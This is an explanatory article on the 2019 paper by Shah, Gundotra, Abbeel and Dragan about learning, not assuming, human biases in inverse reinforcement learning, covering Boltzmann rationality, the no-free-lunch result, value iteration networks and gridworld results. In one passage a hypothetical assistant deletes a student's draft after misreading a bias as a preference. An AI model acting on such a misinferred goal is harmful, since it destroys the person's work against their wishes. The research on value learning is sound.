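# Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan on learning, rather than assuming, human biases

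## Inferring goals from people who make systematic mistakes

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a neural network can learn a person's systematic mistakes from records of what the person does, so that a machine can then infer what the person wanted. Learning the mistakes gave better inferences than assuming the wrong kind of mistake, but the network was an imprecise planner, and this imprecision worsened the inferences far more than the learning improved them.

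The question belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the part of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. IRL is appealing because engineers find it hard to write down exactly what a machine should aim for, and a slightly wrong goal can have unintended side effects. If a machine could infer the goal from examples of people pursuing it, nobody would need to write it down.

### Rewards, policies and planning

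Researchers in this field split a task into a world model and a reward function. The world model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the time horizon. The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state, representing how much the demonstrator (the person or simulated agent being observed) wants it. A planner turns a world model and a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

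For small tasks there is a planner that makes no mistakes, called value iteration. It works with Q(s,a), the total reward a demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, averaged over the states the action might lead to. γ, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Value iteration starts with every value at zero and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

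A walker is at a junction, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Turning left leads straight into a donut shop worth 6. Turning right leads to a street with no reward of its own, and a café worth 8 is one step further on. After one round of updates, left scores 6 and right scores 0, because one round does not carry the café's value back to the junction. After the second round, right scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the best policy is to turn right.

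IRL runs this in reverse. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and they found at once that the answer is rarely unique. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all. They dealt with this by preferring reward functions that set the observed policy as far apart as possible from its rivals. Many later researchers put the problem in Bayesian terms instead. They begin with a prior over reward functions and multiply it by the probability of each observed action under each candidate:

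P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁|s₁,r) × P(a₂|s₂,r) × …

Inferring a demonstrator's reward function depends on the probability that someone with a given reward function would do what the demonstrator did. That probability has to come from a model of how people choose.

### What Boltzmann rationality gets wrong

A model of perfect choice will not do, since it gives any inferior action a probability of zero and a single slip would rule out the true reward function. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

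P(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a)

If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the Q-values, so a gap of zero gives an even split and a gap of 3 gives about 95 to 5. Many versions multiply Q by a "rationality parameter" β, which sets how noisy the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the demonstrator gets closer to always picking the best action.

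The same formula underlies much of current chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons using the formula's two-option form, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold β constant, as if every judgement were equally reliable. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a near-even vote is also ambiguous. The two answers may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that takes effort to notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a near-tie.

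Boltzmann rationality handles random slips well because they cancel out over many observations, but systematic biases don't, because they recur in the same direction. Suppose someone wants to spend the evenings studying but gives in to television nine times out of ten. The model fits this 90–10 split only if the Q-value of television exceeds that of studying by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The algorithm therefore treats a weakness as a preference, and a strong one on a scale where a gap of 1 produces a 73–27 split. Observing a thousand more evenings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

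The true reward function looks very implausible under this model. If studying is worth 1 more than television, the model predicts a lapse on 27% of evenings, and the chance of exactly nine lapses in ten is roughly 1 in 19,000. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Shah said that to keep the true reward, one would have to believe that the person flips a coin every time and that it keeps coming up tails.

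### Hyperbolic discounting, worked through

Hyperbolic discounting is a well-studied mathematical model of giving in to temptation. A reward r that arrives after t days feels worth r/(1 + kt) now, where a larger k means that value falls faster with delay. For example, a person with k = 0.2 per day might face a choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31.

| Option | Felt value on day 0 | Felt value on day 30 |
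|---|---|---|
| $100 on day 30 | 14.3 | 100 |
| $110 on day 31 | 15.3 | 91.7 |

A month ahead, the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the same person, with the same k, takes the $100. The curve drops steeply over the first day of delay and is nearly flat by the thirtieth, so waiting one more day lowers a reward's value much more when the reward is immediate than when it is a month away.

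The constant factor γ in the Bellman equation cannot produce this reversal. With a discount of γ per day, the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ, so anyone who prefers to wait on day 0 still prefers to wait on day 30. An IRL algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality and is given only the choices made on day 30 will therefore infer that the person does not think the extra $10 is worth a day's wait, even though on day 0 the person would have said it was.

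### The debate before 2019

Nobody in this debate thought that people are perfectly rational. The disagreement was over what to do about it.

One answer was to treat imperfection as noise and assume as little about it as possible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave this approach a principled basis in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over routes match the features of the observed routes, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the data require. If there are no chance events, the probability of a whole path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This rule is closely related to the action-by-action rule above, but the two can disagree. In one of their examples, the path rule gives three equally good routes a probability of one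 third each, while the action rule gives one route a half and the others a quarter each.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, fitting it to a fifth of the usable trips and holding back the other 7,403 for testing. On the test trips, its most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually took, against 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The model predicts drivers well, but these results don't show whether the learned weights are the drivers' real preferences. If drivers habitually took a detour that they would all regret on reflection, the model would score higher by reproducing it. The method also has a guarantee from Abbeel and Ng (2004) that a learner whose routes match the demonstrator's features on average performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever weight the demonstrator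 gives to each feature.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argued that finding any reasonable account of what a person wants is a wide-open problem, even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. More accurate prediction does not help, because a perfect model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a machine has to disregard the person's mistakes, which requires a model of those mistakes. Christiano accepted that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

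Shah similarly said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018) that if the algorithm assumes people act optimally, a machine that pursues the inferred reward will only recover human performance. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead allows the machine to do slightly better. A machine that optimises the inferred reward can then avoid the demonstrator's random mistakes, but it will repeat the systematic ones because they were inferred to be preferences.

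The natural response is to include the mistakes in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their simulated diners walk through a small town where the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. A "naive" diner expects their preferences to stay the same along the way, so they take the short route and give in when they reach the donut shop. A "sophisticated" diner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the diner's preferences, beliefs and degree of discounting from the diner's choices.

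Allowing for time inconsistency can change which preference is inferred from the same choices. In one test, the diner ate donuts on two days out of three and went to the café once, by the long route. Under a model without time inconsistency, these choices imply a preference for donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, because the detour makes sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people shown the same three days, 54% also chose the café, but the margin of 7 points either way does not rule out an even split. Clearer support came from an experiment in which 120 people, who had already seen the diner favour the café, rated explanations of a single walk. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These tests compare the algorithm with human judgements about imaginary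 diners, who have no real preferences to check the answers against.

Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), gave a further argument for modelling biases, and then a reason to distrust the models. They illustrated the argument with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do such a task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, an algorithm that assumes optimal choice plus noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she does it, the algorithm attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

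A model can also get things other than discounting wrong. It may infer that someone who walks to a café that has already closed enjoys walks, or that someone who keeps forgetting passwords intends to reset them. Steinhardt and Evans call this misspecification, meaning that the true account of the person lies outside the family of models being considered. It is hard to detect from predictive accuracy. If a person does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model that assumes the person likes boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that has the goal right but makes small errors elsewhere can easily score lower.

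Some cases may have no clear answer. In Davey's *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), an interview with Evans, a person promises to clean the house and then can't resist a last-minute party. Evans asks whether the person is biased or values living for the moment, and he doubts that behaviour alone can show which.

Shah and colleagues started from the problem of misspecification, and their example shows how modeling the wrong bias can backfire. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality can't correct for the mistake, because under that assumption a student who underestimated the work looks the same as one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the designer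 instead assumes hyperbolic discounting, which is a real bias but not the one at work here, the algorithm infers that the student values the late nights in the short term. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan proposed learning a demonstrator's biases from data rather than assuming them. If the demonstrator's policy is the output of a planner applied to a world model and a reward function, then the biases are in the planner, and a neural network might learn it. However, a no-free-lunch result proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward function from their planner, so the practical question became how few extra assumptions would be enough to separate the two.

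### How the paper came about

The project was Shah's first research after joining the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He told Filan that at the time he expected a superintelligent system to act as if it were maximising some utility function, so giving it the right one was vital. IRL was a natural way to find that function, but existing methods assumed that humans were optimal. Listing every human bias by hand looked hopeless, so he decided to "throw deep learning at the problem". His co-authors were Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, all at Berkeley. Of Shah's advisers, Dragan had the most input. She favoured experiments in the style of the natural sciences, which is why the paper states a hypothesis and names the variables it manipulates, as few machine learning papers do.

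The team submitted an earlier version to ICLR 2019 under the title *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*. The final paper appeared in the June 2019 proceedings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, where the team presented it as a talk.

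## The no-free-lunch result and the two algorithms built around it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any reward function can explain a record of someone's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, so the record alone can't reveal which reward function the person has.

### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote p(R) for the policy that a planner p produces from a reward function R. They assumed that the observer already knows the person's complete policy π and the environment, so watching for longer would add nothing. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. They proved that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the pair compatible.

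To prove the no-free-lunch result, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so observing π can't rule out any of them.

The problem arises even with only two squares. If a walker starts on the right-hand square and steps left, at least three explanations fit the move equally well.

| Planner | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Predicted move | What a machine with this reward function would do |
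|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Left | Help the walker go left |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Left | Keep the walker on the right |
| Indifferent (always steps left) | 0 | 0 | Left | Nothing in particular |

The minimiser works for tasks of any size. The planner −p reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. This sign flip is the most dangerous of the alternatives, since a machine that maximised −R would do the worst possible thing for the walker.

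Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example than a person who pursues the opposite of what they want. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Seeing Alice's reasoning procedure might reveal which one she has, but only to someone who already knew what each part of the procedure represented.

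Researchers already knew that IRL has ambiguities. One is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best. Others disappear if the observer can watch an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. The new ambiguity may remain however many environments the observer sees, because a planner can be wrong in the same way in all of them.

It can also be costly. The regret of a policy is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied machines that receive a distorted reward signal, and they proved a bound that Armstrong and Mindermann carried over to IRL:

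worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × largest possible regret

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the machine's policy earns V, so the machine's regret is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the machine's policy earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Both reward functions fit the evidence, so the evidence cannot determine which is true. In the two-square example, a machine that sends the walker left with probability q has a regret of 1 − q under R and q under −R. Tossing a coin minimizes the worst-case regret, which is then ½ when the largest possible is 1.

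Armstrong and Mindermann submitted the paper to the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), which published the reviews. One reviewer thought that this bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and saw the main contribution as the claim that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Why simplicity does not single out the true reward

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple explanations. One might expect Occam's razor to rule out a planner that merely has the observed policy written into it. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

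They considered three "degenerate" pairs:

- an indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- the greedy pair with both signs reversed

A program for π needs only a few extra lines to become a program for any of these degenerate pairs, so each pair is only slightly longer than the shortest program for π. Any compatible pair, including the true one, also yields a program for π, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations. Similarly, (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), since the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

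Both proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as negating a reward function or picking the largest of several numbers, take little code. The results would fail in a language designed so that the true pair is written as "0" and every other pair is very long. Counting running time as well as code length does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketched a proof that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum, and that the other two also do if the planner can read the reward function's source code.

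These results show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. For Occam's razor to favour them, the true pair must also be noticeably more complex, and this part is not proved. Armstrong and Mindermann call it Conjecture 9 and give three arguments for it:

- A reasonable account of a person has to say how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people would have to include such differences.
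- Judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Picking one set of judgements adds information that is not in the behaviour.
- People have been thinking about human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple recipe for separating what people want from how they go wrong.

The reviewer who had praised the simplicity result also questioned this step. The submitted version assumed that the true pair remains complex even for someone who already knows the policy, which the reviewer called strong and unjustified. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

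The argument may prove too much, because a version of it applies to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and this split has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Or the initial conditions could be the whole history of the universe, with laws that do nothing. Either description is only slightly longer than the shortest program for that history, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

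The case for Conjecture 9 also has a gap, because the true pair can be complex without being more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it might run the true planner on the true reward function. Every degenerate pair would then contain the true pair plus a little extra code, and a search for the simplest explanation would find the true pair first.

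Armstrong answers the comparison with physics by arguing that the stakes are different. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody needs to choose between this theory and Einstein's to make a prediction. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine will do very different things depending on which one it acts on.

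He answers the second objection by pointing out that the true pair specifies, for every situation, how far the person falls short of their own goals, whereas in the degenerate pairs this shortfall is either zero or the same everywhere. The true pair should therefore be longer, unless the shortfall can be calculated in some simple way from behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a way, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

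The sign-flip problem does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest explanation, the sign-flipped pair would be only a few symbols longer. A strict simplicity prior would favour the shorter pair, but which pair needs the extra minus signs depends on the language used to describe them, since "minimise cost" is as short as "maximise reward".

How much this matters for neural networks is less clear. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the argument. In an introductory note to it, Shah pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and he considered it only suggestive about regularisation, which refers to techniques that push a model towards simpler solutions during training.

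### Three assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that IRL is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The question is how many of these a machine would need. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one reader suggested that a few obvious facts would help a lot. He had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed reason enough to reject a reward function that preferred the stabbing. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong answer is easy to reject, but he thought so many would remain that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right answer by hand.

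Shah and colleagues tried to assume very little. Their Assumption 1 is that the demonstrator plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This is meant to exclude planners that have a separate rule for every task. An indifferent planner, for example, would have to memorise what the demonstrator did in each of thousands of mazes.

Taken literally, the assumption excludes nothing, because a single function can still contain the instruction "in this maze do one thing, in that maze do another". Shah told Filan that he could not write down a formal meaning for the assumption, and that it depends on the planner being simple or reasonable in some sense. In the code, the assumption means using one neural network for all the tasks. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and the team added a mild penalty on large weights.

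Assumption 1 does not remove the sign flip, because "always minimise" is a single, simple planner. If a demonstrator walks towards the best square in each of a thousand mazes, a minimiser given the reversed reward function for each maze predicts every step correctly, so more mazes would not help. The team therefore needed a second assumption and tried two alternatives.

Assumption 2a is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It rules out the minimiser, which is as far from optimal as a planner can be, but allows ordinary biases. It is weaker than Boltzmann rationality, which specifies the exact form of the demonstrator's mistakes.

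Assumption 2b is that the demonstrator's reward function is known for some of the tasks. If an observer knows that the left-hand square is worth 1 and the right-hand square 0, they can rule out that the walker is a minimiser, because a minimiser would stay on the right and the walker steps left. With enough known tasks, the observer can also measure subtler biases and allow for them in the other tasks. We rarely know exactly what someone wants, but Filan mentioned that economists get close by paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, which is not true of money.

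### A neural network that imitates value iteration

To learn a planner from data, the team needed a neural network that could represent many planners, including biased ones. They chose the value iteration network (VIN), which Tamar, Wu and colleagues had designed for problems such as navigating a maze (*Value Iteration Networks*, 2016). Ordinary networks could learn the mazes they trained on but did poorly on new ones, so the designers wanted a network that would learn to plan.

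A VIN exploits the fact that on a grid, one step can only lead to a nearby square. To update the value of a square, value iteration needs only the rewards and values close to it. This is the kind of calculation that convolutional networks perform on images. A convolution slides a small window of weights across a picture and takes a weighted sum at each position. In a VIN the pictures are a map of rewards and a map of current values. In the notation of *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), one round is:

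Q⁽ᵏ⁾(s,a) = Σ_δ [ Pᴿ(a,δ) R(s+δ) + Pⱽ(a,δ) V⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(s+δ) ]

V⁽ᵏ⁾(s) = maxₐ Q⁽ᵏ⁾(s,a)

Here δ runs over the positions in the window, and Pᴿ and Pⱽ are the learned weights, with a separate set for each action. The first line produces one map of Q-values per action. The second takes the highest Q-value at each square to form the new map of values. Feeding this map back in K times performs K rounds of approximate value iteration.

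The weights represent the transition probabilities, and a bias can enter through them. Suppose a demonstrator who tries to move up succeeds 80% of the time and slips to the left or right 10% of the time each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct weights on the next values are 0.72 for the square above and 0.09 for each side. If the square above is worth 10, the left is worth 0 and the right is worth −5, moving up is worth 7.2 − 0.45 = 6.75. An overconfident demonstrator might plan as if the move succeeded 95% of the time. The weights then become 0.855 and 0.0225, and moving up seems to be worth about 8.44. A network trained on this demonstrator's behaviour can reproduce the error by learning the wrong weights.

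Value information spreads only a short distance in each round, so K has to grow with the size of the grid. Shah and colleagues used ten rounds, but Shah told Filan he thought this was too few for the network to represent value iteration exactly. When the network kept learning badly, Shah tried to work out by hand the weights that would make it plan optimally, and found that no such weights existed for the original design. Adding a convolutional layer to the part that processes rewards made optimal planning possible and also greatly improved the trained network.

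Filan asked Shah why he had not kept the weights he had found by hand. Shah recalled that they picked the right action but got the Q-values wrong. For example, the best action might score 3.3 and the next best 3.25. Such weights are good enough for choosing a route, but not for predicting how often a demonstrator will choose each action.

### Training the planner and inferring the rewards

All the operations in a VIN are differentiable or nearly so, which lets a computer calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted policy. The network f_θ takes a world model w and a reward function r and returns a policy, with θ standing for all its weights. The team compared this policy with the demonstrator's using cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to something the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator always steps left in some square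 and the network gives that step a probability of 80%, the loss there is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. At a probability of 10%, it is 2.30. The total loss L is the sum of these losses over squares and tasks.

The team could reduce the loss in three ways. With W for the list of world models, R for the reward functions and Π for the demonstrator's policies, these are:

- Train the planner: hold R fixed and adjust θ to minimise L(f_θ(W, R), Π).
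- Infer the rewards: hold θ fixed and adjust R to minimise the same loss.
- Train jointly: adjust θ and R together.

To infer rewards, the algorithm keeps altering the reward map it feeds into the network until the network's policy matches what the demonstrator did. Shah and colleagues compare this to a technique for studying image classifiers, in which researchers alter an input picture until the classifier gives a particular response.

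Algorithm 1 relies on Assumptions 1 and 2b. It first trains the planner on the tasks with known rewards, so that the weights encode the demonstrator's biases. It then freezes the weights and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. Suppose the overconfident demonstrator performs all the tasks and, in one with unknown rewards, takes a short path beside a dangerous area. An algorithm that assumed optimal planning might infer that the area was not very bad. The trained planner models a demonstrator who underestimates the risk of slipping, so the same path is compatible with a large negative reward.

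Algorithm 2 relies on Assumptions 1 and 2a, and has no known rewards to learn from. It works as follows:

1. Generate random world models and reward functions.
2. Use value iteration to compute the optimal policy for each.
3. Train the network to imitate these policies, which makes it an approximately optimal planner.
4. Hold this planner fixed and infer a first set of rewards from the real demonstrator's behaviour.
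5. Starting from these weights and rewards, train both jointly on the demonstrator's behaviour.

By the end of step 4, the algorithm has done standard IRL, which attributes all of the behaviour to the rewards. Step 5 lets it attribute some to the planner instead. If the demonstrator makes the same odd choice in many mazes, one change to the shared weights may explain it better than a separate change to every reward map.

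The algorithm uses the assumption that the demonstrator is near optimal only to set the planner's starting weights. The loss doesn't penalise the planner for moving away from these weights during step 5, so how close it stays depends on incidental choices such as the size and number of training steps. When Filan asked why the team did it this way, Shah said it was "just the first approach that occurred to me" and that it seemed to work. Filan suggested adding an explicit penalty on the distance from the optimal planner's weights. Shah had not considered this, but agreed it would be easier to control and was probably better.

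The starting weights also have to prevent a sign flip, in which the model learns a minimiser with reversed rewards. This would fit the demonstrator's behaviour just as well as a maximiser with the true rewards, so the loss does not favour either. In practice, training that began near the maximiser did not drift to the minimiser, and Shah has said he has no compelling explanation for this. Moving from one to the other may require passing through planners that barely respond to rewards. Those would predict the demonstrator's behaviour badly, and gradient descent tends to avoid changes that increase the loss.

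## Experiments with simulated biased agents

Scoring an inferred reward function requires knowing the true one, which is not possible with real people. Shah and colleagues therefore simulated their demonstrators. They gave each one a reward function and a bias, recorded its behaviour, and tested how much of the reward function each algorithm could recover.

### The gridworlds and the demonstrators

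The demonstrators moved around random 14×14 grids. At least half the squares were open and the rest were walls. Seven squares carried a reward, which could be negative, and the demonstrator could reach all seven from its starting square. On each turn it could step in one of four directions or stay put, and a step sometimes slipped sideways. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, reran this benchmark with much of the original code and listed settings that the 2019 paper leaves out. In their version, the demonstrator starts at the centre, the slip setting is 0.2, each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.95.

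Each run used 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy that specified what the walker would do in every square of the grid. For Algorithm 1, which learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, the team supplied the rewards for 7,000 of these policies and had it infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2, which starts from a near-optimal planner, got all 8,000 policies without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal walker for its initial training. The team averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

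One demonstrator planned optimally. The team built five biased ones by altering value iteration:

- The myopic walker plans over a short time horizon, which amounts to stopping value iteration early. At the junction described earlier, with a donut shop next door and a better café one step further on, a walker who stopped after one round would give the café no weight at all.
- The overconfident walker plans with transition probabilities that understate the risk of slipping, as in the earlier example.
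- The underconfident walker makes the opposite error and takes long detours around penalties it would probably never have hit.
- The naive and sophisticated walkers discount hyperbolically.

For the last two, the team followed Evans and colleagues, who wrote the value of an action d steps in the future as:

U(s, a, d) = r(s,a)/(1 + kd) + expected U(s′, a′, d+1)

Here a′ is the action the walker expects to take in the next state. A naive walker predicts a′ by assuming its later self will still see that moment as d+1 steps away. A sophisticated walker resets the delay to zero when it predicts a′, because the choice will be immediate by then.

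Suppose k = 1, a donut shop is worth 5 and a café is worth 9. The short road reaches the donut shop after three steps and the café after five, while a detour reaches the café after six. At the start, the donuts feel worth 5/4 = 1.25, the café by the short road 9/6 = 1.5, and the café by the detour 9/7 ≈ 1.29, so the naive walker takes the short road. Two steps later, the donuts are one step away and feel worth 5/2 = 2.5, against 9/4 = 2.25 for the café, so the walker stops for donuts. The sophisticated walker foresees this stop, values the short road at 1.25, and takes the detour.

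Each of the six simulated agents has two versions. One always takes an action with the highest Q-value according to its own, possibly biased, planning. The other adds Boltzmann noise, which can have a considerable effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying forever on a square worth 1 per step yields 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. For an agent ten steps away, wasting one step lowers the value by only about 0.6, so the noisy version, choosing between stepping forward and standing still, would step forward about 65% of the time.

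### The baselines and the score

The team compared the two algorithms with baselines that made the two usual assumptions in IRL, that the demonstrator is optimal or that the demonstrator is Boltzmann rational. For each assumption, they trained a VIN on simulated demonstrators of that kind, froze it, and inferred rewards through it. They used a VIN for the baselines, although an exact planner was possible, so that all the methods had the same kind of imperfect planner and any difference in scores should come from the demonstrator model rather than the quality of the planning.

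This is a sensible control, but it handicaps the baselines. Shah acknowledged to Filan that someone who simply assumed Boltzmann rationality would not need a neural planner and would do better without one.

The score is percent reward:

percent reward = 100 × (true reward from planning optimally for the inferred rewards) / (maximum possible true reward)

An exact planner uses the inferred rewards, so the VIN's errors affect the score only through those rewards. An arbitrary reward map scores about zero, because the positive and negative rewards in these grids roughly balance. A map with every sign reversed would send the planner to the worst square and score far below zero.

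Shah told Filan that in these grids the score depends mostly on identifying the best square. Other rewards matter if they lie on the way, or if a slightly smaller one is much closer. Suppose the best square is worth 1 per step and another, equally close, is worth 0.9. If a map swaps these values, it scores about 90. A map that marks the best square correctly and leaves the other six blank can score close to 100, provided no penalty lies on the route. A high score therefore shows that the algorithm found what the walker wanted most, but gives little indication of whether it learned the walker's other preferences.

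### What learning the planner gained

The table gives percent reward for each demonstrator. The averages with and without noise are simple means of six rows. The last column is for an exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
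| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| **Average without noise** | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Noisy optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
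| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| **Average with noise** | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 48.1 |
| **Overall average** | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues predicted that learning an unknown bias would beat assuming the wrong one, and on average it did, but most of the differences came from noise. With noiseless demonstrators, assuming optimality did as well as either learning algorithm, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. The team suggests that a biased demonstrator who still ends up on the best square shows where that square is, which is nearly all an algorithm needs to score well on percent reward.

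Assuming optimality fails when the agent is noisy, because a planner trained only on optimal agents has to treat a random step as evidence of some reward. Assuming Boltzmann rationality fails when the agent acts without noise, probably because such an agent looks like one for which every alternative is far worse.

Algorithm 2 slightly outperformed the better baseline both with and without noise, and it didn't need the kind of walker specified in advance. That is useful to an engineer who doesn't know how noisy people are at some task. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm learned systematic biases. The optimal baseline is the same as Algorithm 2 stopped before joint training, so the gap between them measures what joint training adds. It added 38 points for the noisy walkers but only 0.4 for the others, whose mistakes were all systematic. On the noisy hyperbolic discounters, Algorithm 2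 did about as well as the Boltzmann baseline. It seems to have learned mostly how random the walkers were.

The best evidence for learning biases comes from Algorithm 1's results on the hyperbolic discounters. The algorithm beat the better baseline by more than 20 points when these agents were noisy and by more than 4 when they were not. Neither of the usual assumptions, optimal behavior or random error, is right for these agents, because reversing preferences is a systematic mistake.

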